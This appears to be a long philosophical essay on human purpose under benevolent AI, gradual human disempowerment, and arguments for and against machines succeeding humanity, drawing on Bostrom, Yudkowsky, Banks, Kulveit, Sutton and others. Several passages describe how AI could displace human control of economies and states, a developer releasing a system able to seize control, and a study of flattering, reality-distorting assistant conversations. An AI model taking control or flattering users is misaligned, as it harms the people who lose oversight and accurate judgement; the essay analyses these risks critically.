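Bostrom is fairly optimistic about deep utopia, for two main reasons. One is that life there could be so good in other ways that people would be better off even if it had less meaning. They could have immense pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty", and their minds could be enhanced to take in more of both. They need not be passive, because AI could give them what Bostrom calls *artificial purpose* by setting them tasks that used all their abilities.

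Bostrom's other reason is that people's lives might still have meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant would fail this test. Bostrom replies that they could orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which they would have more opportunity to do than people have now, and he asks why that should not be enough for a meaningful life.

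Loving people without being able to help them may be enough to give some people's lives meaning. An old woman who can no longer do much for her grandchildren can still love them, and it would be cruel to call her life meaningless. But most people in her position have looked after someone in the past, and people born into deep utopia never would have. Hammerton also points out that Bostrom does not say how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether they would make up for its loss.

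Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, says much of Bostrom's book is about how people could find purpose in one another. Games with friends, promises and family traditions give people reasons to act that a machine cannot take over, because the others involved want those particular people to take part. The reviewer is more impressed by a point Bostrom makes only briefly, that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Losing purpose may then worry mainly the rich Western academics who discuss it, and someone who lived for millions of years might outgrow the worry. That is possible, though traditions that teach detachment often require years of demanding practice, and in deep utopia a machine could produce the same detachment overnight without it.

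### From agents to patients

Bostrom's people might still want to act and find that nothing required it. The philosopher John Danaher is concerned that people would stop wanting to act. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2017), distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can harm or benefit but who do not set and pursue moral goals of their own. Adults are both. His argument is as follows:

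1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency, and makes them live more as moral patients, threatens some of the foundational values of civilisation.
2. Current and future trends in robotics and AI are likely to do this.
3. So these trends threaten some of those foundational values.

Danaher does not think machines would take away anyone's status as an agent. He compares agency to a muscle, which a person can have without using. To support the first premise, he notes that liberal states justify rights by people's capacity to run their own lives, and that slaves and women fought hard for recognition of that capacity.

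To support the second premise, Danaher follows people as they retreat from one area of life to another. Machines first take their jobs, which provide income but also let people develop virtues and provide for others. A basic income would replace the money, but he calls it in some ways an "agency-denying" solution because people receive it without producing anything. They might then turn to politics. But an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm flagged possible fraud, and who cannot understand why it did, does little more than approve the algorithm's decision. That leaves private life, where people already let software choose whom they date and push them to exercise.

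This argument applies even if the machines are benevolent. Danaher illustrates it with the film *WALL-E*, in which robots genuinely care for the human passengers of a spaceship, who ride around in motorised chairs and watch screens. Kittay's defence of dependence does not really answer him, because she was defending people who cannot do things for themselves, while he objects to adults no longer doing things they could do.

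The second premise is the weaker one. Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* (2020), replies that Danaher needs to show that AI would otherwise be friendly, and that most people would give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. If we assume the machines are benevolent, only the second claim is in doubt. People with dishwashers have not generally become passive, and many use the time they save for something they care about more. Danaher accepts that losing agency in one area can increase it in another, but his case depends on machines entering every area at once. Even then, a benevolent system could detect that people were becoming passive and do less for them. But if it held back only to give them practice, their efforts would be exercise, much like the tasks in Bostrom's account of artificial purpose.

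### Passengers in the Culture

Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist, imagined a society in which all this has happened and people are mostly happy. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes about thirty trillion people who live for three and a half to four centuries without money, disease or laws. Superintelligent Minds run their ships and habitats. Anyone may call a referendum on anything, and nothing is compulsory. But Banks acknowledges that the Minds have little need for people, and he gives humans on a starship a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

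Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of friendly AI, thinks this is the Culture's main fault. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares the Minds to Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia book *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are supposed to be the book's heroes, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats the witch, and could have done so without them. Similarly, he argues, the Minds do everything important in the Culture, so its people are no longer the main characters in their own story. Treating people kindly does not help, because the Minds do not need humans "and yet the humans need to be needed".

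Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer a world with the same health, wealth and freedom but no Minds. He would like humans to grow more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, perhaps until they become Minds themselves, and then decide together what other minds to create. Until then, he does not want them to have superintelligent persons as rivals, so he thinks the first superintelligence should be a powerful system without consciousness.

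Readers raised good objections in the essay's comments. One pointed out that among billions of people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and then overshadow everyone else. Preventing this would mean holding that person back to protect other people's sense of importance, which is an odd reason to limit anyone. Another reader thought that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. If so, the world Yudkowsky asks readers to compare with the Culture might not last.

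Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited but "also hate to feel useless", and he gave the Culture a remedy called Contact, an organisation that helps less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds could do this faster, and that a life whose only justification is rescuing people loses it when nobody is left to rescue. By Banks's own account, Contact is also a weak remedy. It is a small part of the Culture and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships, so its good works let them feel only "vicariously useful". In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), Banks compared Contact at its worst to a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers, though he thought it was still better than nothing.

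Banks's better defence is that people in the Culture do not measure themselves against the Minds. He told Roberts that they make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do it better. Human labour has become something like play, and in his notes he says that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not". If Gay had grown up in the Culture, she might have played the violin all her life without ever hoping to be great.

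Yudkowsky suggested changing people's emotional makeup as an alternative to keeping superintelligences away, and Banks seems to think that education could do much of this. That may work, since people already vary a good deal in how much they mind being second best. But people would then have learned to live without being needed, and some would find it sad to have to teach children that.

### Better rules instead of better outcomes

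A powerful AI could also help people in ways that leave them more to do. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky identifies two dangers in being helped by something much stronger. The help may be so thorough that the outcome no longer depends on people's choices, or people may trust the help so much that they stop trying. He compares the second danger to the risk that children of rich parents will have little reason to become capable.

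He illustrates the first with money. An AI's goal is for a woman to make at least $1,000,000 in a year. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250 and leaves. If she had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. She would have ended up with the same amount either way, even though she seems to have made 99.975% of it herself.

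Suppose she earns *E* dollars, where *E* is less than a million. The AI's gift is 1,000,000 − *E*, so her total is:

*E* + (1,000,000 − *E*) = 1,000,000

Her work doesn't change her total. Now suppose a second AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. Her total is 1,000,000 + *E*, or $1,999,750 if she works as before. This AI gives her 4,000 times as much as the first, but every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. Yudkowsky concludes that the larger gift may interfere less with her life. By this reasoning, the basic income that troubles Danaher threatens agency less than a benefit that shrinks as people earn more.

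Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should improve the background rules of the world and let people work out what to do within them. He got the idea from law, where judges follow precedent so that people can predict the consequences of their actions and plan around them. Similarly, everyone knows that gravity does not adapt to individuals, so engineers can learn to use it and nobody prays to it to spare their aeroplane. An AI that answered individual requests would be more like a god, and people would spend their time petitioning it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictures a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it.

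This would answer much of the worry about purpose, because people's choices would have real consequences again. But some people would make serious mistakes that the AI could have prevented. A reader also objected that good rules might be too complicated to resemble gravity. Enforcing even a simple rule like "No child drowns" would require recognising children, water and danger, and deciding when to act. That takes intelligence, so people might again be dealing with a ruler. Yudkowsky replied that a rule only has to be predictable to people, as a sensible judge's decisions are. He admitted that modern legal systems fail even this test, since nobody can know all the regulations.

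### A complaint from November 2026

Jack Despain Zhou, who writes as Tracing Woodgrains, published *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* on 25 November 2026, the day Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will. Zhou (2026) says he had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI, but his daughter was about to be born and he did not want her to grow up in a future someone else had designed. When he read Alexander on handover and Amodei on a world in which AI does everything essential, he had the same reaction each time: "I don't want this."

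Zhou's complaint resembles Yudkowsky's. He fears that powerful people will hand a machine "the pen that writes the story of our species", and he wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, not one that solves all their problems and makes them irrelevant. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou thinks nobody has one. He sees each person as a coalition of wills struggling for control, often productively, so no machine could find out what someone really wants and deliver it. If he is right, people could not delegate the task of working out what to want, however capable machines became.

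Zhou also describes losses that have already begun. He sat through a presentation whose slides Claude had obviously written, and he now finds the same style in videos and articles people send him. His writing is so distinctive that a current model can often identify him from as few as ten or twelve messages. This worries him but also makes him proud, because nobody had that voice until he built it. He fears that millions of people are giving up the chance to build their own. In an earlier essay he wrote that, partly because of AI, his artistic skills would always remain minimal, whereas Gay had practiced for years before giving up.

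These are one writer's impressions, and he mentions people who use language models to make art that is entirely their own. But his impressions fit Danaher's argument better than Bostrom's. The speaker was still needed, since the audience would probably have preferred his own words, but he chose to let Claude write the slides.

### The experience machine

A defender of benevolent machines could reply that purpose is a feeling and machines could supply it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, and that they want to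 be a certain kind of person, which they could not be while floating in a tank.

If Nozick is right, a system could not solve the problem by making people *feel* indispensable. Yudkowsky agrees and says he wants to actually steer his own life. A commenter on his essay suggested simulations in which everyone could be a hero to digital people who sincerely admired them. But the superintelligence would have arranged the danger these heroes faced and could have ended it at any moment.

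People's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may partly be a preference for the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's claim that contact with reality matters more than anything else, although the other half did want to leave.

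Unlike people in Nozick's tank, people under a benevolent system could know exactly what their situation was, and could really play the violin and raise children. Danaher, who defends virtual worlds in his later work, argues that much of what people call virtual is real, and vice versa. Two friends who meet in an online game are really friends, and one really beats the other. The experience machine is therefore a good argument against deceiving people, but not against a life of leisure without deception. People who need to feel needed would still face an awkward choice in deep utopia, because a machine could give them that feeling only by misleading them.

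### Games and real achievement

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits thought leisure could include real achievement. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* counts his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) among the founding works of game studies. In it, Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she uses clubs and starts hundreds of metres away because the difficulty makes the activity worth doing. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines satisfied every need, and concluded that people there would spend their lives playing games.

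This is a good answer to the complaint about masochism. A machine could put the ball in the hole, but it could not play the game for the golfer, because the rules require her to hit the ball herself. Overcoming the obstacle takes real skill even though the obstacle is artificial. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the late 1990s, and millions of people still play and care about winning.

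Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), builds on Suits. He argues that work makes most people miserable and that they should welcome its end, then invent games and explore virtual worlds. He also considers a "cyborg" utopia, in which people merge with machines to keep up with them. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he rejects it because it would keep people working and preserve the injustices of the present economy. Danaher therefore keeps his worry about moral patients, but he thinks people can remain agents if they stop competing with machines and set goals that machines cannot meet for them.

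Games are a weaker source of purpose for people who want to discover something. A friend of Zhou's used Claude to improve the best "tool-assisted speedrun" of the video game Pokémon Blue, meaning the fastest known sequence of button presses, found with the help of software. The friend had never attempted the game but set a world record after a couple of days of prompting. People who complete the game by hand can go on as before, but those who enjoyed finding a route that nobody knew will have nothing left to find once a machine has found the best one. Mathematicians may feel they face the same problem with theorems.

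According to Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), another philosopher, Christopher Yorke, argues that Suits's utopia is unintelligible because Suits does not say what its games would be like, though Suits himself says people should start designing them now. Requiring such a description seems too strict. Nobody in 1800 could have described a modern video game, but someone could have sensibly and correctly predicted that people would invent absorbing new games.

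Suits himself was less sure that games would be enough. At the end of the book, his Grasshopper has a vision of utopians who come to believe that lives spent only on games are hardly worth living. They start to persuade themselves that the houses they build by hand are better than those a computer can produce. Yudkowsky likewise complains that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. A retired surgeon could become just as good at an equally difficult game, and her achievement would be real, but it would not help any patients, which may have been what she cared about.

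### Replaceable people

One reply is that hardly anyone is indispensable now. If a surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would have hired someone else, and most of her patients would have recovered anyway. Banks made a similar point to Roberts while explaining why he wrote more about killers than victims. He said that most of us are average people with "nothing much to distinguish us", who live, have children and die, and that this is how it should be. If people already find purpose in jobs that thousands of others could do, it should not trouble them that machines could do those jobs too.

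This refutes a rather vain version of the worry, in which a life has purpose only if nobody else could have done what the person did. Gay may have held something like it, since she wanted to be a great musician, and few people can be one even without machines. But a nurse on a night shift can have a purpose without being the best nurse in the country, as long as her patients would be worse off if nobody came. Any one nurse is replaceable, but if all of them stayed at home, people would die. In deep utopia, all the nurses could stay at home for good and no patient would notice, except perhaps one who had grown fond of a particular nurse.

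One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that human work would still be useful because of what economists call comparative advantage. A country that is worse at making everything can still trade profitably with a better one by concentrating on what it is least bad at. Another reader replied that this fails when the better producer can copy itself. Suppose one unit of resources can support either a person who makes one widget or a Mind that makes a thousand. Anyone who only wanted widgets would spend the unit on another Mind. A benevolent system would still support the person, but out of kindness rather than for the widget.

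People are already irreplaceable in their relationships, and machines threaten this source of purpose least. A man whose wife is ill wants her in particular to recover, and she may want him in the room even if he is useless as a nurse. This kind of purpose could survive deep redundancy almost untouched, as long as people still preferred one another's company to a machine's.

Humanity as a whole is also irreplaceable now, because no one else can decide what it will become. Each person's share in that decision is tiny, and most people rarely think about it. But Yudkowsky and Zhou mainly fear losing this role, and neither a good marriage nor a difficult game would make up for it. A benevolent machine could leave the decision to people, but only if it would let them choose badly.

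## Replacement by machines: how it could happen and whether it would be a loss

Zhou fears that a few powerful people will hand humanity's future to a machine. People could also lose it without anyone handing it over or any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies, governments and other institutions might need people less and less, and then stop serving them. Nobody has to intend this. Each step, such as hiring a cheaper assistant or following better advice, could look like an improvement to the person who takes it.

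### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, since the systems cannot run without human work and thought. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

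Most people get their share of what society produces through wages, which firms pay because they need workers. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, a firm that kept its human staff out of kindness would lose business to firms that did not. People without wages would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make things for them. Production could shift towards what other companies, governments and the machines needed, such as chips and power stations.

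In *culture*, ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, shrank from several thousand members to a handful. If machines wrote most of the news, stories and arguments, and passed them on to one another, an idea could spread even if it ruined every person who believed it.

The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and obey its orders. When hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup in August 1991, their own special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A government that taxed data centres and used machines as police would have much less to fear from strikes, tax revolts and mutinies. It might still hold elections, but its leaders would have fewer reasons to respect the results.

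These losses would reinforce one another. People who lost their wages would probably ask the state for a basic income. That might keep them comfortable, but they would then depend on the state for everything just as it stopped needing them. Companies that had grown rich from automation could pay for lobbying and for media that praised machine judgement, and a public that trusted machines more than officials might welcome cuts in human oversight. People can now use one system to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies, but that becomes harder if they are losing influence over every system at once.

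A formal model from 2026 describes one part of this process. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them. If *N* equal firms share the market, a firm that replaces a worker bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales. It therefore ignores this fraction of the damage:

1 − 1/*N*

When one of ten firms automates, it ignores the 90% of the resulting lost sales that fall on its rivals, so all ten automate further than is good even for their owners. A firm with no rivals would take the whole loss into account. A firm can reduce its excess automation by bargaining with its own workers, but that doesn't address the sales its rivals lose. An agreement among all the firms would solve the problem, but it would never form in a large market.

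The model supports the claim that sensible decisions by each firm can lead to an outcome none of them wants. But it assumes that firms still need human customers. If firms could prosper by selling to one another and to machines, owners would no longer lose anything by laying people off, and the workers would be even worse off.

### States that live on oil

No country has yet stopped needing its people, so Kulveit and colleagues turn to the closest existing case, *rentier states*, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Their rulers do not have to bargain with taxpayers, and many allow their citizens little say in government.

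*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but exaggerates it by grouping Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is rich, and its citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive free health care, but they do not elect a national parliament. Because its citizens are well provided for but have little power, Saudi Arabia illustrates life under a benevolent ruler better than a poor country would.

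Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found no sign of this effect. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the profits. If they are right, the danger comes less from the wealth than from who collects it, and a country could still decide who collects the wealth from AI.

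Norway is the best-known counterexample. It found oil in 1969, put most of the revenue into a fund now worth about two trillion dollars, and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Like many of the countries now building or buying advanced AI, it had already been a democracy for decades when it found its new source of wealth. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a sudden fortune that citizens did not work for. But Norway still depends on its people. Most adults have jobs, and withdrawals from the fund pay for only about a quarter of the national budget. Nobody knows how well its democracy would last if the fund paid for everything and machines did all the work.

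### Whether aligned machines would protect their users

The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that well-aligned machines would not let this happen to the people they served. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would stop earning wages but would still own companies, land and machines. All income would go to human owners, whose AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Machines might produce most culture, but people would still decide what sold because they would have the money. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer.

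Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He accepts that economic and cultural change could concentrate power without anyone plotting a coup. Whether a few humans remain in charge may make little difference to a person who owns no shares and whose vote nobody needs. It matters more to those who want to know whether humanity as a whole could lose its future.

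Kulveit replies to Davidson that it matters whom the machines are aligned *to*. AIs that ran a ministry would probably serve the ministry rather than the minister. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the Middle Ages, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Machines could likewise earn fortunes in the names of shareholders who had no real say. Kulveit also thinks culture forms people's preferences, so having the money would not protect them if machines had taught them what to want.

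English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invading army in 1688. Shareholders and presidents would probably also notice a loss of control and resist it. Still, the English example shows that ownership on paper can outlast control by centuries. Losing control also matters more when people have no other income. Someone who loses their savings but can work will usually manage, while someone who lives entirely on dividends or a basic income needs the state to keep enforcing their claim.

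Kulveit and colleagues accept part of Davidson's reply, since they also propose developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. For this to work, ordinary people would need delegates about as good as those working for companies and governments, and they would have to want honest ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, gives some reason to doubt that they would. It looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, give them judgements that were not really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others. The study did not follow users to see whether they were harmed. Still, if people prefer an assistant that flatters them,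 companies will be tempted to build one.

The legal proposal *How to Count AIs* (2026) would have AI agents operate through a special kind of company. It answers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans would keep these powers in law, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that the powers will lose their practical effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence over consequential decisions and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on machines nor a decade of lost influence is enough to meet this definition. The vote protects people as long as a government that lost an election would actually have to leave office.

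In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He points out that every feedback in it makes matters worse, as though people would watch their decline without organising against it. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may or may not walk through.

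This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But workers in the past could resist partly because employers needed them, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs achieves nothing. Resistance would therefore work best early on. This also weakens Davidson's suggestion that people can leave the problem until they understand it better because gradual dangers leave time to respond. They would understand it better later, but they might have less power to act.

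### The case for welcoming successors

Some people would not see even complete replacement as a disaster. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the natural next step in evolution (openparliament.ca). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that successionist ideas have gained momentum. It distinguishes people who welcome a successor but oppose any human suffering from more extreme believers, such as the founders of a church devoted to worshipping an AI "Godhead".

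The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). Human beings pass on both genes and culture. Moravec thought culture had become the more important inheritance, and that machines would soon be able to carry it without us. He saw these machines as our children in every way that mattered. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Some people might go with them. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and then removes the original tissue, until the whole mind runs on a computer.

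Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from trial and error, sees this change as a stage in the history of the universe. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that dust had become stars, stars had made planets, planets had given rise to life, and life was now producing designed minds. In his view, people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but they could understand a mind they had designed, and so improve it. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He warned against "entitlement", the feeling that the future should always suit us because we were here first. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, one to embrace with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's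 *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis tries to find a purpose for humanity in its replacement. She takes up Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Davis argues that carbon compounds can form living things unaided, but natural selection could never line up the billions of parts in a computer chip. Carbon-based minds therefore had to come first, and "man evolved to mine the silicon". She does not think the superintelligence would be alien, because today's AI learns from almost everything people have written, and the superintelligence would carry small traces of nearly everyone who ever posted online.

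The best version of successionism combines two of these ideas. If love, joy and understanding make human lives valuable, they should be just as valuable in a mind made of silicon. And our descendants will replace us whatever we do. In the very long run, they may differ from us as much as we differ from our ape ancestors. Few people grieve over that, so it is hard to see why it should matter so much what their descendants are made of.

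Sutton's appeal to inevitability adds little, since expecting replacement, like expecting handover, is no reason to want it. The comparison with children also offers limited comfort. Children usually outlive their parents because the parents grow old, but a machine that took over from humanity might replace people who could otherwise have gone on having children and grandchildren. Patel also objected to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. A successor can therefore be our offspring, natural or artificial, without being good.

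Davis cites Nozick's example of people who discover that aliens bred them for food, a purpose that would hardly give their lives meaning. Being the bootloader for a superintelligence is better only if the superintelligence is worth creating, which she calls the most tenuous part of her case. She replies that being made of carbon gives humans no special insight into morality, and that our own moral progress would look strange to our ancestors. Her reply is fair, but it gives no particular reason to expect the machines to be good, since a system could learn every love poem ever written without loving anyone.

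### Taking humanity's side

Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The charge of speciesism, which the philosopher Peter Singer made famous, is that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered that charge in the essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. He argued that nothing, including human beings, is important to the universe, because the universe has no point of view, and that people don't need that kind of importance to justify caring about one another. He also rejected the comparison with racism, because racists have usually felt they had to invent further grounds, such as false claims about intelligence, while "he's a human being" already works as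 a reason to help someone.

Williams then imagined aliens who take over the Earth. They are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, they know human history well, and they conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve until humanity is gone. Some people might feel bound to agree because the aliens have judged impartially. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

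Williams's aliens resemble the machines in this debate, and the example shows that it matters whose good a machine aims at. A machine that aimed at the good of all minds might have a reason to remove people, while an equally kind and wise machine that aimed at people's good would not. The example is weaker as a defence of loyalty to humanity, because a racist can also ask which side you are on. Williams does make it plausible that people are entitled to prefer their own kind, as parents may save their own child before a stranger's. But parents may not do whatever they like to strangers, so loyalty to humanity would not by itself permit people to mistreat conscious machines.

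The bioethicist Nicholas Agar defended a more limited loyalty in *Humanity's End* (2010), a book against radical human enhancement. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) explains his *species-relativism*, the view that our values come from the kind of beings we are, so we have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would make us something else. Agar also thought radically enhanced people would see their interests as separate from ours and would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well, because we could not understand what they were doing.

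Hughes was one of the four writers Agar attacked in his book, and he still thinks Agar was wrong about enhanced humans. In his view, a woman with a neural implant for dementia is still somebody's daughter, and still votes and pays taxes. But he now thinks Agar's argument holds for superintelligent machines. He would admit to the moral community only beings prepared to live with us in rough equality under rules both sides can understand. For machines he recommends a "conservative immigration policy", under which a democratic state examines their values and behaviour and extends their legal status as they earn trust.

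This position lets Hughes take machine consciousness seriously without concluding that machines should inherit the Earth. It depends heavily on his claim that enhanced humans arrive one at a time while superintelligent machines are arriving all at once. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, machines could also arrive gradually, as one useful product after another, and a state might never have to decide whether to admit them. "Rough equality" is also a demanding condition. A benevolent superintelligence might fail it, however well it behaved, because it was so much more capable than everyone else.

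Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that many of the people who build AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all beings that can feel. If machines could feel more pleasure than people from the same energy and exist in far greater numbers, this view would require giving them nearly all the resources. Philosophers have long used such a "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism, and Hendrycks thinks AI could create real ones.

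Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses giving 99.99% of resources to machine minds and 0.01% to humans. He compares the human share to a terrarium, but 0.01% of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is ten million stars, and Shulman and Bostrom offered the split as a compromise that would satisfy both sides almost completely. Hendrycks's better point is that nobody controls events so exactly. If the public voted to keep humans in charge, and a developer believed that this would prevent trillions of happy machine lives, the developer might be tempted to release a system that could take control anyway.

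The evidence that developers think this way is weak. Hendrycks relies on the impressions of one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they think machines would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think machines would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between AI company staff and leading effective altruists, but these do not show what anyone would do in a crisis. He grants that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. He has advised xAI, a competitor of the company he criticises most.

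As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes *Eigenism*, a theory that people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. This fits the way most people treat their families. But it also seems to permit caring less about foreigners or people of another religion, and slave owners might have found it easier to accept than impartiality. It might not even favor humans over machines. If Davis is right that AI inherits human culture, some people could feel more closely connected to a machine they talk to every day than to a stranger on another continent.

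### Consciousness, loyalty and consent

Successionists who care about well-being need the machines to be conscious. If machines had no experiences, replacing humanity with them would destroy everything these successionists value, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Bostrom once described a future of technological wonders with nobody to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Successionists who value intelligence or complexity for its own sake, as some of Sutton's admirers do, can worry less about whether machines are conscious. But they have to explain what would be good about a universe full of intelligence in which nobody felt anything.

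This uncertainty favours waiting, even for a strict utilitarian. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. If there is even a small chance that the machines feel nothing, spending a few centuries finding out would be a small loss by comparison. So a careful utilitarian and Bernard Williams could support the same policy for a long time, though the utilitarian would be willing to give way to machines in the end.

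Better science would not settle their disagreement about loyalty. If everyone knew that the machines were conscious, happy and kinder than people, a utilitarian would object only to the harm done to those being replaced. Williams and Agar would still object to the replacement itself, because they do not think that people must justify their existence by being the best use of resources. The same principle protects human beings from one another. Few people think, for example, that a family should give up its home merely because a happier family would enjoy it more.

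The two sides come closest to agreeing on consent. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. That principle would rule out killing anyone, and probably also racing to build a successor while most of the world objects. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Under Sutton's principle, those people could consent to their own disappearance but not to anyone else's.

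Consent is harder to judge if humanity gradually disappears, as Moravec imagined. South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each in 2024. At that rate worldwide, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to about ten within twenty generations. Nobody would have forced anyone, and people who are never born cannot object. Many of those who chose not to have children might still be horrified by the total result, just as the firms in the layoff model end up worse off after decisions each made freely. And if people had stopped wanting children because machines were more agreeable companions, it would be hard to say how far the choice had been their own.

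## When a wiser system may override a person's own choices

If a benevolent system noticed that people were having too few children to replace themselves because machines had become such good company, it would have to decide whether to interfere. It would face the same decision on a smaller scale whenever somebody lit a cigarette or set off up a dangerous mountain. Luck's optimal freedom permits a master that interferes only when doing so is right, but does not specify when that is. Philosophers, doctors and courts have long argued about the smaller cases, but they have assumed that the protector is another human being.

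### Mill's reasons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He thought a person's own good was a reason to advise or plead with them, but not to compel them.

One of Mill's arguments against interfering in people's private lives is that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When the public does interfere, he says, it will probably do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place".

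Another argument is that people develop judgement and self-control by making choices. Mill wrote that someone who lets others plan their life needs no ability beyond an ape's talent for imitation. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace the people of his day with them, even though he found those people unimpressive.

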